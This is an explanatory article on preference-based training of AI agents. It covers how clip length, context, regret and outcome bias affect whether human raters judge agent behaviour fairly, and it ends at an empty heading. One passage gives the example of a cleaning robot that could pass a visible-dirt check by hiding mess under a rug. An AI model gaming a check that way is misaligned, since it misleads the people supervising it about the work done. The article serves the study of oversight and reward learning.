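# What information human raters need to judge an agent's behaviour fairly

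## How people compare an agent's behaviour, and what makes a comparison fair

Developers of AI agents, systems that act over many steps, often train and check them by showing people two pieces of behaviour and asking which is better. In a simple case from simulated robotics, a person compares two video clips, each one to two seconds long, of a one-legged robot called Hopper. The written instructions rank moving right above standing still, and standing still above moving left, and use height only to break ties. Suppose the robot hops to the right and lands low in the left clip, but stands tall and drifts a little to the left in the right clip. The left clip is better because direction takes priority over height.

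Christiano, Leike and colleagues wrote those instructions for contractors in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). The contractors judged several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips per task and spent three to five seconds on a typical pair. A person who judges a pair is called a rater, and each judgement is called a comparison. The rater can choose the left clip as better, choose the right clip as better, call the two equal, or say they cannot tell.

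Comparisons are useful because many goals are easier to recognise than to write down. It is unclear, for example, how to express "scramble an egg" as a formula over a robot's sensor readings. Scoring every moment of an agent's training would take a person hundreds or thousands of hours, and Christiano and colleagues found that people compare more consistently than they score. The rater does not have to be good at the task either. In the survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) liken the human trainer to a sports coach, whose feedback helps an athlete who performs better than the coach ever could.

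### From comparisons to a trained agent

The agent begins with a policy, a rule that determines what it does in each situation, or the probability of each possible action. With an untrained policy, the agent acts more or less at random. Each attempt at the task produces a trajectory, which is the full sequence of situations and actions. Software cuts short pieces, called segments, out of these trajectories. Raters see segments because whole trajectories hold too much for a person to take in.

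Next the software pairs the segments and sends them to a rater. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward predictors at once and chose the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most, although they found that this gave worse results than random pairing on some tasks. The software records the rater's answers in a database. A clear choice counts fully for the chosen segment, a tie counts half for each, and a "can't tell" is discarded.

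The next step is to fit a reward model to the database. A reward function gives each step a number according to how good it is, and a reward model is a reward function learned from comparisons. The agent then trains on the reward model by ordinary reinforcement learning, using trial and error to collect as much predicted reward as possible. As its policy changes, it produces new behaviour, and raters receive new segments to compare. This process has to continue throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues gathered comparisons only at the start, their agent for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it played the same long volley over and over.

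The fitting step needs a link between rewards, which are numbers, and comparisons, which are choices. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for working out scores from paired contests:

P(first preferred) = logistic(reward sum of first − reward sum of second)

Here logistic(x) means 1 / (1 + e^−x), which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives the steps of one segment a total of 5 and the steps of the other a total of 3. The difference is 2, and logistic(2) is about 0.88, so the model predicts that a rater will choose the first segment 88% of the time. The penalty is −ln 0.88, or about 0.13, if the rater chooses that segment, and about 2.1 if the rater chooses the other. Fitting the model means adjusting the rewards to make the total penalty over the whole database as small as possible. Elo ratings in chess similarly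 use the gap between two players' points to predict the odds that one beats the other.

Raters also make mistakes. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that raters answer at random one time in ten, which lowers the prediction in the example from 0.88 to 0.84. The prediction can then never exceed 0.95, however large the gap in reward.

Random slips are a smaller problem than the formula's main assumption about people, which is that their choices depend only on the partial return (the sum of the rewards inside the segment). *SP3O* (2026), a paper on training agents from segment comparisons without a reward model, describes this as the assumption behind most existing work. It leaves out the value of a state, which is the total reward expected from that point on under a given policy. For example, the robot in two Hopper clips might cover the same ground but end one clip balanced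 and the other tipping onto its face. The partial returns may be equal even though the final states differ in value, and a rater who sees the fall coming will probably take it into account.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) describes raters as adding up the reward within a segment and then adding an estimate of the reward that will follow. In this account, a comparison depends on the rater's beliefs about the future as well as their goals, so wrong beliefs can be mistaken for odd goals. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) propose that people respond instead to regret, which is how much worse the choices in a segment were than the best available ones.

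### What a fair judgement turns on

Research on decisions has long distinguished a good choice from a good result. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician goes ahead. Twenty students rated the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died, though the physician knew the same things in both versions.

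Twenty students is a small sample, and each of them saw both endings. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people who each read only one ending. These participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after success and 0.45 after failure, a wider gap than in the original experiment. A gap remained even among people who said that outcomes should not count.

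Baron and Hershey accept that judges can sometimes use results to assess a decision. They separate what only the actor knew, what only the judge knows, and what both know. The result adds nothing to an assessment of the decision when the judge has all the information the actor had. But if the actor knew things that the judge does not, a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision, and it may be the best evidence available. Raters of AI agents often lack information the agent had, since a video clip does not show what the agent's sensors registered. Telling raters more about the agent should therefore reduce their need to rely on results.

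Here, a fair judgement is one that depends on what the agent did and could have done, and not on luck, missing footage or a false picture of the agent. Luck can make an unwise action look good. Knox and colleagues give the example of buying a lottery ticket, where a rule that counts only the reward inside the segment will favour the purchase whenever the ticket wins. A clip can also mislead by leaving out the mistake that caused a crash or the recovery that followed a stumble. A rater who blames a robot for hitting a box that its camera could not detect has a false picture of the agent.

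The 2017 instructions already dealt with part of this by telling raters of video game clips not to worry about how the agent had got into its situation, so that an agent would earn no credit for having more lives left. If the game character was already dead when the clip began, raters were to treat the clip as average play. But the instructions also asked raters to judge results, by telling them to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and to decide only on events they had witnessed. This does little harm where chance plays little part and consequences arrive quickly, but in a task full of gambles it would teach the agent to gamble. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or results, and that training and the design of the screen can push them towards one or the other.

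Three kinds of information might make a judgement fairer: a longer segment, context, and knowledge of the agent. Context is information outside the behaviour that affects how good it is, such as the rules of the task, the user's situation or what came before. Knowledge of the agent covers its abilities and its intentions, meaning what it was trying to achieve given the knowledge it acted on. If a clip opens with Hopper in mid-stumble, a longer clip might show how the stumble began. A note that the floor was slippery would be context. The rater might also learn that the robot's knee cannot bend any further, or that the robot was trying to stop. Each of these facts could change the verdict, and none can reliably replace the others.

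Raters also need to understand the task. Christiano and colleagues asked their raters to play each video game for five minutes before judging an agent's behaviour in it. For a game about a delivery van, Knox and colleagues had raters read instructions, drive the van through a series of practice maps, and then answer questions about the rules. The researchers discarded the data of people who scored poorly.

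### Four yardsticks

Studies use four measures of whether extra information improves raters' judgements: how well the judgements match a known reward function, how much raters agree with each other, how good a policy trained on their labels is, and whether they correctly judge if the agent did its task. The same information can improve one measure but leave another unchanged or make it worse.

Raters' answers can be checked against a reward function only if somebody has written one down. In the delivery game, reaching the destination earns 50 points, hitting a sheep loses 50, and each move loses 1 or 2 depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Knox and colleagues told their raters these amounts as sums of money and kept 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. With the rewards known, a computer can work out which segment is better and check each answer for accuracy,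 meaning whether it matches the known right answer. "Better" still needs a definition, because two segments with equal partial returns can differ in regret, so the same rater may look careful or careless depending on which measure is used. The reward function must also concern things that raters can see. Christiano and colleagues removed a penalty on torque, the turning force in a robot's joints, because torque does not show on video.

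Agreement measures only whether raters give the same answer. It is the most convenient measure because it doesn't require a right answer, and *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) reports that many teams treat it as a substitute for one. The paper, which draws on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects, objects that raters can agree while sharing a misreading of the instructions or a false assumption. For example, outcome bias could lead every rater to mark down a sound decision because it ended badly, and they would all be wrong despite agreeing perfectly. Two people who want different things from an agent may also disagree without either being mistaken.

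Some agreement is also due to chance. Two raters who each press the left key nine times in ten, without looking at the screen, will agree on 82% of pairs. For this reason, *Counting on Consensus* (2026), an overview of agreement measures for language data, recommends statistics that correct for chance.

Researchers can also judge raters' labels by training an agent on them and measuring how well it performs. This is closer to what a developer wants, but the result depends on everything else about the training as well as the raters' skill. Christiano and colleagues compared human raters with a synthetic one, a program that always chose the segment with the higher true reward. For a simulated robot called Ant, the human labels produced the better agent, apparently because the instructions told people to favour a robot that was standing upright, which helped the agent learn to move.

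When people judge finished work, it matters most that their verdict is correct. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked people whether a web-browsing agent had answered a question correctly. In the last of their three studies, twelve participants found errors faster with a redesigned display, but their final verdicts were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Speed and confidence are therefore poor measures of whether a verdict is correct. *HANSEL* (2026), a study of 14 people checking web agents' answers, also treats the time and effort of checking separately from its correctness.

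### Training an agent and checking its work

These standards reflect two different jobs. A rater who helps to train an agent gives many quick, relative answers, and training can still work if some of them are mistaken. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online book on training language models from human feedback, points out that the answer a rater chooses is often only better than the alternative shown, rather than correct, and that a model can learn from a pair in which both answers are wrong.

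A person who checks finished work needs to know whether the agent did the task correctly, not only whether it did better than another attempt. Someone who asked an agent to buy museum tickets, for example, needs to know whether the tickets are for the right day. The checker may need the user's exact request and the agent's trace, which is the record of its plan, actions, stated reasoning and screenshots. A trainer with four seconds to compare each pair of clips could not read a trace. Information that helps in one job may be useless or distracting in the other, so a result about training clips does not necessarily apply to the review of completed tasks.

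*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a survey of research problems, gives the example of a robot that cleans an office. The designer cares whether a user who spent a few hours inspecting the office would be happy with it. Nobody can spend hours on every training example, so the robot learns from quicker questions, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot could pass that check by hiding the mess under a rug.

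Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check unaided. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* used the term for the problem of supervising a system effectively with only a small amount of careful inspection. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) applies it to systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. Researchers have made progress in limited settings, but according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such methods in production.

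## The case for short clips, and how length changes accuracy

Simulated robots can practise for thousands of hours at little cost, but a person has to watch any behaviour the developer wants judged. One view is that, because human time is scarce, developers should show raters the shortest clips they can understand and ask for their judgements often.

Short clips make faults easier to locate. If a rater rejects two seconds of driving, the fault must lie in a few actions, but rejecting an hour-long drive doesn't show which turn was at fault. Each answer is also only a choice between two options, however long the rater spent watching. For that reason, *SP3O* argues that many comparisons of short segments give more information than a few comparisons of long ones, even when the total footage is the same.

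Short clips have also saved a lot of labour. Earlier researchers, such as Akrour and colleagues in 2012, asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues switched to short clips and collected about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time. Their raters saw less than 1% of what the agent did. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, while a day of computing for the same experiment cost about $25.

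### How the 2017 raters coped with short clips

The clips lasted 1.5 seconds in the robot tasks and 1.7 seconds in the Atari video games. Raters supplied 700 comparisons for a robot task and 5,500 for a game. The robot agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward function, but results in the games were more mixed. The researchers also used 900 of their own comparisons, in less than an hour, to teach Hopper to do backflips, a behaviour for which nobody had written a reward function.

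Christiano and colleagues chose these lengths based on how long people took to judge the clips. Longer clips were much more helpful per clip but much less helpful per frame. Raters needed a while just to understand what was happening in very short clips, so shortening them further saved almost no time. For longer clips, judging time grew roughly linearly with clip length. They tried to choose the shortest length at which this was true. They also reported that longer clips of the games were often easier to compare because they gave more context than a single frame.

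This rule is sensible, but it is based on how quickly people judge clips. It identifies the length at which people understand what they are watching, but they could still be judging it badly. The paper also gives no figures for judging time at different lengths, so readers cannot tell how sharp the change was or whether it came at the same length in every task.

The researchers ran one experiment on length, in which they replaced the clips with single frames. The agents did much worse, and matching the original results would have taken significantly more comparisons. The labels came from the synthetic rater, not from people, so the result shows that the reward model learns less from a comparison of single frames even when every answer is correct. The experiment didn't measure how often people misread a single frame. It also covered only the robot tasks, because the reward model for the games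 needed several frames in a row.

Clips may help partly by reducing ties. In games where points are rare, two clips often both contain no points, and the synthetic rater then rates them as equal. Christiano and colleagues note that, because they used clips instead of single moments, such ties never made up a large majority of their data.

The clearest sign that clips can be too short for people came from Qbert, a game in which the player changes the colour of blocks without jumping off the side. The agent trained on human comparisons never learned to beat the first level, while agents trained on synthetic labels eventually performed almost as well as those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers suspected that people found short clips of Qbert confusing and hard to evaluate. This would not affect the synthetic labels, which came from a program that only adds up points.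 It remains a suspicion because they trained only one agent per game on human labels, and those labels had other problems. Contractors working on the same game were sometimes inconsistent with each other, and they labelled clips at an uneven rate.

The written instructions supplied some of the information missing from the clips. Raters played each game for five minutes before judging it because, according to the instructions, it is often hard to tell what a game is about from short clips. The contractors for the robot tasks did not practise first and relied on a sentence or two of rules. For a robot arm that had to keep its tip close to a red dot, one rule was that staying at a medium distance throughout was better than being close for a while and then far away. Even a 1.5-second clip can contain good and bad moments that a rater has to weigh against each other, and a longer clip will contain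 more.

Raters for the games were also instructed to avoid answering "can't tell" unless they were truly confused. This gets more comparisons answered, but a rater who half understands a clip will then guess, and the database will record the guess as a preference.

### A budget for the rater's time

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a rater has 600 seconds and needs 3 seconds to get oriented in each new pair of clips, plus 1 second for each second of clip length. With 1-second clips, each comparison takes 4 seconds and the rater completes 150. With 2-second clips the rater completes 120, and with 10-second clips only 46.

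Lengthening clips from 1 second to 2 doubles what each clip shows and reduces the number of comparisons a rater can make in a given time by only a fifth, because with 1-second clips the rater spends three-quarters of the time getting oriented. Lengthening them from 2 seconds to 10 cuts the remaining comparisons by more than 60%. Christiano and colleagues described this pattern, which favours clips that are short but not as short as possible.

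The sum leaves out how much information each answer carries, which is measured in bits. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, an answer that is always right carries 1 bit and a random guess carries none. At 90% accuracy an answer carries about 0.53 bits, and at 70% about 0.12. The table applies these values to the same 600 seconds, first with equal accuracy at every clip length and then with accuracy that improves as clips get longer. The accuracy figures are invented too.

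| Clip length | Comparisons | Total bits if raters are always 90% accurate | Total bits if accuracy is 70%, 90% and 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 150 | 80 | 18 |
| 2 seconds | 120 | 64 | 64 |
| 10 seconds | 46 | 24 | 33 |

If length makes no difference to accuracy, the shortest clips are clearly the best choice. If very short clips confuse people, 2-second clips are much the best, and even 10-second clips are better than 1-second ones. The case for short clips therefore depends on how often raters are right at each length, which can't be worked out from the budget.

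Bits also don't measure what the answers are about. A rater could give thousands of accurate answers about 1-second clips without ever seeing a mistake that takes ten seconds to unfold. The endless volley in Pong is an example, since any two seconds of it would look like competent play. Raters may also tire faster when they have to start on a new clip 150 times rather than 46.

### What happens after the clip ends

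A short clip also makes the rater guess more about what happens next. *SP3O*, from August 2026, analyses this problem mathematically. Like *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, it assumes that raters add an estimate of future reward to the partial return, and it allows that estimate to be wrong.

The software uses the raters' judgements to estimate how well a policy performs on average. Longer segments reduce the harm from wrong guesses about the future, because the guess concerns events further away and the analysis gives distant rewards less weight. But if the rater can watch only a fixed number of steps, longer segments also mean fewer segments, and an average over fewer segments is less reliable. With probability 1 − δ, the two effects together keep the error within this limit:

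error ≤ [1 / (1 − γ)] × √(L × ln(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) × ν

L is the length of a segment in steps, and N is the total number of steps the rater watches before the next policy update. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly later rewards lose weight. ν is the largest possible error in the rater's guess about the future. As L increases, the square-root term in the formula grows and the last term shrinks.

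Suppose γ is 0.9, ν is 2, N is 10,000 and δ is 0.05. The limit is about 2.19 for one-step segments, 1.38 for 10 steps, 1.13 for 20 and 1.37 for 50, so 20 steps is the best of these four lengths. Longer segments can be better when the rater can watch more steps. With four times as many, the limit is 0.62 for 30-step segments and 0.70 for 20-step segments.

The result assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, the segments are independent samples, and the rater's error about the future never exceeds ν. Two of the formula's simplifications mean that somewhat longer clips may be better than it suggests. The budget counts only the steps watched and adds nothing for each new question, but real raters need time to get oriented, so very short segments take more time than the formula implies. The formula also keeps ν the same at every length, although a rater who has watched an agent for longer may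 be better at predicting what it will do next.

The formula uses the total that the rater had in mind for each segment, but a comparison shows only which total was larger. The training method in *SP3O* estimates the difference between the totals by asking many raters to compare the same pair and counting how many prefer each segment. In the robot experiments, it used 50 simulated answers per pair. Having 50 people judge every pair would use up much of the time that short clips are supposed to save.

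The experiments support the basic trade-off, but only with simulated raters. The researchers tested clip lengths from 5 to 40 steps on a running robot called HalfCheetah, using six budgets, and the best length rose with the budget. The simulated rater's guess about the future was the reward the agent went on to collect in that run. This guess could be unrepresentative, since a single run may be lucky, but it did not include the mistakes people make when they extrapolate from a video.

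The same paper also compares segments with whole trajectories. According to its review of earlier work, nobody had previously justified the advantage of segments or examined it in theory. In three robot tasks, the segment method beat three whole-trajectory methods for at least one segment length once the tasks were long enough. In a language task, the researchers trained a model to write less toxic text by comparing either single sentences or complete passages. As the passages grew from 64 to 256 tokens (word fragments), toxicity fell faster with training on sentences and more slowly with training on passages. The training methods differed in other ways too, and toxicity suits short segments unusually well because a reader can usually spot it within one sentence. Contradictions between the first sentence and the last would be a harder test of short segments.

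Knox and colleagues tested length differently in an appendix, using synthetic raters in 30 randomly generated versions of the delivery game. They used segments of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 10 and 20 steps and measured how often the learned reward function led to a nearly optimal policy. They expected a trade-off because longer segments cover more combinations of events but make it harder to work out which event led to the verdict.

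The effect of segment length depended on how the synthetic raters judged. When they judged by partial return and made no mistakes, longer segments clearly helped. The average rank correlation between length and success was 0.80, where 1 means that every increase in length improved the result. When these raters sometimes made mistakes, the correlation fell to 0.51 and the improvement was smaller. When the raters judged by regret, length made little or no difference, which makes sense because a single step is enough to show how far a choice fell short of the best one.

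This experiment held the number of comparisons constant, so raters watched twenty times as many steps at the longest length as at the shortest. A developer who pays for viewing time would get fewer comparisons with longer segments, and their advantage might disappear. But segments can also be too short. Knox and colleagues proved that if raters judge by partial return, the sum of the rewards in a segment, and see only one step at a time, even unlimited comparisons may fail to identify a suitable reward function. The argument for very short clips is therefore stronger if people respond to the quality of decisions than if they add up rewards.

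### When the two clips look alike

Few studies have directly measured how clip length changes the accuracy of real raters. The remarks from 2017 included no figures, and both *SP3O* and the appendix on segment length used simulated answers. There is better evidence on how accuracy changes with the difference between the two clips.

Suppose one robot earns 0.1 more reward per step than another. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rater who sees one step will prefer the better robot 52% of the time. This rises to 73% after 10 steps and 95% after 30, because the advantage adds up. A longer clip will help less if the rater judges average speed instead of total reward, or if the robots take turns being ahead.

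In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) used 1.5-second clips to measure how the similarity of two clips affects labelling accuracy. They sorted pairs by the gap in true reward, themselves labelled 60 pairs for each size of gap, and checked their labels against the right answers. They made more mistakes as the gap shrank. Because they knew the tasks well, unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain the errors.

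Many systems, like the one from 2017, make this worse by favouring pairs on which their reward predictors disagree. Mu and colleagues show mathematically that if the predictors' errors are random and of similar size, the predictors will disagree most about pairs whose true rewards are close. These systems therefore tend to show raters the pairs that raters are most likely to get wrong. Christiano and colleagues compared this method with random choice, but they used synthetic labels, which are correct however close the pair, so their test could not have detected the extra rater errors.

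In Mu and colleagues' remedy, the agent first practises a range of distinct behaviours without reward. The software then looks for pairs that come from behaviours with different expected rewards and on which the predictors disagree. They tested this with a scripted rater that guesses whenever two full runs earn similar totals. The share of pairs that this rater could tell apart rose from 33% to 48% in one running task and from 24% to 46% in another. In two tasks with a four-legged robot, the gains were only 2 and 3 percentage points.

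Pairs might also become harder to judge as training goes on, since a competent agent produces fewer obvious failures. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) ran the largest relevant experiment, reported in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* They recruited 2,033 people to judge a simulated two-legged robot that was learning to stand, walk or run. Fifty people judged each pair, and the majority answer became the label. For comparison, the researchers trained other agents on synthetic labels. They scored every agent relative to one trained on the true reward, which scores 1.

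After the first round of comparisons, when people and the program had labelled the same clips, the walking agent scored 0.87 with human labels and 0.69 with synthetic ones. Human labels also produced better scores for standing and running. Metcalf and colleagues think this is because people called ties when neither clip was much good, while the program always picked a winner.

The order reversed later. Feedback ended after 190,000 training steps, and the agents kept training with the reward models they already had. Over the remaining steps, the standing agent averaged 0.61 with human labels and 0.96 with synthetic ones. The gaps were smaller for walking (0.80 with human labels, 0.91 with synthetic) and running (0.53 and 0.60). Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people find it harder to guide an agent once its behaviour is close to the target.

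Their own data make that conclusion less certain. Agreement among the raters rose during training, from about 0.1 to 0.45 on a scale that corrects for chance, and the researchers suggest elsewhere that choosing became easier. In the final rounds, human labels matched the program's less often for walking but slightly more often for standing and running. The experiment does not distinguish between two possible explanations. People may have easily seen which clip was better overall but missed the finer differences that a nearly competent agent still had to learn. Or the reward models trained on people's choices may have been worse at scoring behaviour that appeared only after the comparisons had stopped.

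Developers cannot solve the problem of hard-to-judge pairs by keeping only the easy ones. When Metcalf and colleagues trained agents on the 100 first-round pairs with the most agreement, the walking agent scored 0.56, compared with 0.87 when they used 100 pairs chosen at random. The standing agent also did worse, while the running agent did slightly better. Pairs that everybody finds obvious may add little to what the reward model has already learned.

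### Choosing questions that people can answer

A useful question has an answer that the software cannot predict but the rater can give with confidence. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that needs to know how fast to reach for a plate, anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second. Asking whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second would halve the possibilities, but a person cannot see the difference. The paper also proves that, under a popular method for choosing questions, no question scores higher than a choice between two identical trajectories.

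Their alternative scores a question as the software's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty the rater would feel when giving it. Suppose the software gives the two answers equal probability, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the rater would also be choosing at random, the score is 1 − 1 = 0. If the rater would be sure of whichever answer they gave, and the software's uncertainty is only about which kind of rater is answering, the score is 1 − 0 = 1.

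Bıyık and colleagues tried this with 15 people judging simulations of a car and of a robot that tosses objects, and with 12 people judging a physical robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by the new method and 15 chosen by the old one, in random order. People found the new questions easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the software had learned from those questions. But the method uses a formula for how people choose to estimate which questions are easy, so those estimates will be wrong if the formula is wrong.

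The same approach can take the rater's time into account. Bıyık and colleagues assign each question a penalty, such as the seconds needed to answer it, and subtract it from the information the answer is expected to provide. They prove that the software should stop asking when the penalty exceeds the expected information for every remaining question. A developer could use this method to set the clip length for each question, showing a longer clip only where the extra footage would make the answer clearer.

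*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) goes further and designs the pairs that people compare. Its software makes several guesses at what the user might want and works out the best trajectory for each. It then searches for a setting in which those trajectories would differ in an informative way, for instance by changing a stretch of road from grass to gravel. A person comparing the results is choosing between two different goals, whereas two random movements might not have differed in any meaningful way.

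The researchers tested the method with 25 people on two tasks: carrying a cup of coffee across a cluttered table and planning a delivery route. Participants knew what the robot was supposed to avoid, so the researchers could check the learned rewards against the correct ones. They compared the method with two others, one that used random trajectories in randomly altered settings and one that used variations on the software's current best guess. The table gives the median results.

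| Measure | Tung and colleagues | Random trajectories | Variations on best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with true rewards, table task | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with true rewards, delivery task | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing (1 to 7, higher is easier) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

In the table task, the advantage in accuracy over random trajectories was not statistically significant, but the other differences in accuracy were. Each participant answered only six comparisons per task, so the study shows that well-chosen pairs can teach a simple reward function very quickly, but not how well the method would work over the hundreds of comparisons that a more complicated behaviour needs.

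Participants in this study saw each path as arrows drawn over a picture of the scene, rather than as video, so they could take in a complete delivery route at a glance. Such a display makes the trade-off between length and time much weaker, because a long route takes hardly longer to look at than a short one. The arrows worked because the raters cared about where the robot went, but arrows would be little use for judging whether it moved smoothly or stopped in time.

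## The case for judging decisions by what else was possible

Knox and colleagues devised a pair of short clips that show a car moving fast near a brick wall. In the first, the car starts out safe and heads for the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, the car is already about to crash, but it swerves and only scrapes the wall. If the car loses points only for touching the wall, the first clip scores higher. Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would still prefer the second.

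A longer clip would show the crash, but any clip can end before the consequences of a decision appear. Knox and colleagues argue that people judge a segment by how good the agent's choices were, regardless of the rewards it contains. To judge this way, a rater needs to know where the segment started, where it leads and what else the agent could have done.

### Partial return and regret

The usual formula for predicting comparisons adds up the rewards in each segment to get its partial return. Knox and colleagues use regret instead. In a task where chance plays no part, the regret of a segment is:

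regret = value of the start − (rewards in the segment + value of the end)

Value here assumes that the agent makes the best possible choices from that point on, an assumption some raters may doubt. Regret is the best total that was possible at the start minus the best total still possible at the end, including what the agent has already collected. If the agent has made no mistakes, the two totals are equal and the regret is 0.

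The situation at the start of a clip matters as much as the situation at the end. The scrape in the second clip involves no regret if a scrape was already the best outcome possible when the clip began, but the same scrape on an empty road would have been a mistake.

A delivery van example shows how far the two measures can disagree. Suppose the van loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 point for each coin, and gains 50 points for reaching the goal. Each coin can be collected only once. The van starts five moves from the goal, so the value of the start is 50 − 5 = 45. In one segment the van makes three moves towards the goal, and in the other it makes three moves away and collects two coins.

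| | Towards the goal | Away, with two coins |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 | −3 + 2 = −1 |
| Moves left to the goal | 2 | 8 |
| Value of the end | 48 | 42 |
| Regret | 45 − (−3 + 48) = 0 | 45 − (−1 + 42) = 4 |

Both measures go into the same logistic formula. The partial returns differ by 2 in favour of the coins, so a rater who judges by partial return will choose the coins with probability 0.88. The regrets differ by 4 in favour of the direct path, so a rater who judges by regret will choose that path with probability 0.98.

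In some tasks, partial return gives no guidance. A chess player receives no reward until the game ends, so any two clips from the middle of a game have the same partial return, even if one contains a brilliant move and the other loses the queen. Similarly, if an agent loses one point per step until it reaches its goal, any two clips of equal length that stop short of the goal have the same partial return, whichever way the agent was heading.

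### How people judged the delivery van

Knox and colleagues used their 1,812 human comparisons from the delivery game to test whether partial return or regret better predicts people's choices. They calculated each formula's average penalty, using the same penalty used to fit a reward model. Always predicting 50% gives a penalty of 0.69. The penalty was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, which correspond to giving the rater's actual answer a typical probability of about 54% and 57%. Regret was the better predictor, but it still left most of the variation in people's choices unexplained.

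The researchers also examined pairs of segments whose partial returns differed by the same amount, so partial return could not explain why people's choices varied among these pairs. Raters still tended to favour the segment in which the van's prospects improved more, with a correlation of at least 0.3.

Regret also worked better for training. When the researchers divided the comparisons into small sets of about 18 to 90, the regret formula led to a nearly optimal policy more often than partial return did. With sets of about 180 or more, both formulas always led to one. But the researchers had collected part of the data specifically to improve partial return's performance, and without that part, partial return produced policies that did worse than moving at random.

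These raters were unusually well placed to judge by regret. The segments were only a few moves long, and the raters had already driven the van on the same map, so they knew where the destination was. Knox and colleagues deliberately made the best route hard to work out from most squares, so raters didn't need a perfect grasp of the alternatives. But a person who watches 1.5 seconds of an unfamiliar robot may not know what else it could have done, and these data don't show how that person would judge.

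### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

Knox and colleagues also proved that raters who judge by regret will always supply enough information to work out how the agent should behave, in the ideal case where they follow the regret formula and compare every possible pair as often as necessary. An action with no regret is by definition one of the best available, so raters who favour low regret reveal which actions those are.

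Raters who judge by partial return may not supply enough information, even when segments are longer than the single steps mentioned earlier. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Changing the reward to a gain of 1 point per step raises the totals of any two segments of equal length by the same amount, so raters give the same answers as before. But the agent now does best by never reaching the goal. The comparisons are therefore not enough to identify which reward function the raters had in mind. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason researchers often make every attempt at a task last for the same fixed time.

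A different problem arises if the raters never make mistakes. Suppose an agent can play safe and get nothing, or take a gamble that loses 10 points half the time and wins a prize the other half. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, raters who judge by partial return will rank the winning clip first, the safe clip second and the losing clip third, so their answers never show whether the agent should gamble. Mistakes would help because people make fewer of them when the difference is large, so the error rate gives some evidence of the prize's size.

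A rater who judges by regret gives this information directly. With a prize of 11, the rater prefers both gambling clips to the safe clip, including the one in which the agent loses. With a prize of 9, the rater prefers the safe clip to both.

The proofs don't establish whether people can judge this way. Regret is informative only if raters can recognise a good decision, which a beginner at chess often can't do. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this assumption. They also note that regret takes more computing than partial return, because the software has to estimate the best available choices under each reward function it considers.

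### Good decisions that end badly

When chance is involved, the simple formula for regret no longer works, because the value of the end includes the agent's luck. Knox and colleagues remove the luck by scoring each action on what it could be expected to lead to:

regret of an action = value of the situation − total reward expected after that action

Suppose the lottery ticket mentioned earlier costs $2 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying $1,000. The ticket is worth $1 on average, so buying it loses an average of $1 compared with keeping the money. The regret is 1 whether or not the ticket wins, but the partial return is 998 if it wins.

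To judge by regret, raters have to ignore luck, and people find this hard even when they agree that they should. In the study of medical decisions described earlier, Baron and Hershey asked the last eight participants whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four said they had ignored the outcome, but all four had rated decisions higher when they turned out well. In the larger replication, Aiyer and colleagues found a ratings gap of 0.64 standard deviations among people who said outcomes should not count, compared with 0.77 or more in the main comparisons.

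Participants in a medical study may suspect that the physician knew something they did not. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment with simple gambles, in which they told 40 people that a fair roulette wheel determined the result. In one case, a man could choose between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300. Participants rated his decision on a scale from −30 to 30. The average rating was 7.5 when he gambled and won, and −6.5 when he gambled and lost.

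The ratings also depended on what would have happened under the option he turned down. When he took the $200, participants rated the decision 15.1 if they learned that the gamble would have paid nothing, but only 9.3 if it would have paid $300. Across the four pairs of such cases, the average gap was 5 points. Raters need to know what an agent's alternatives were likely to lead to, but showing them how a rejected option would actually have turned out brings a second piece of luck into their judgment.

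### When consequences are the better evidence

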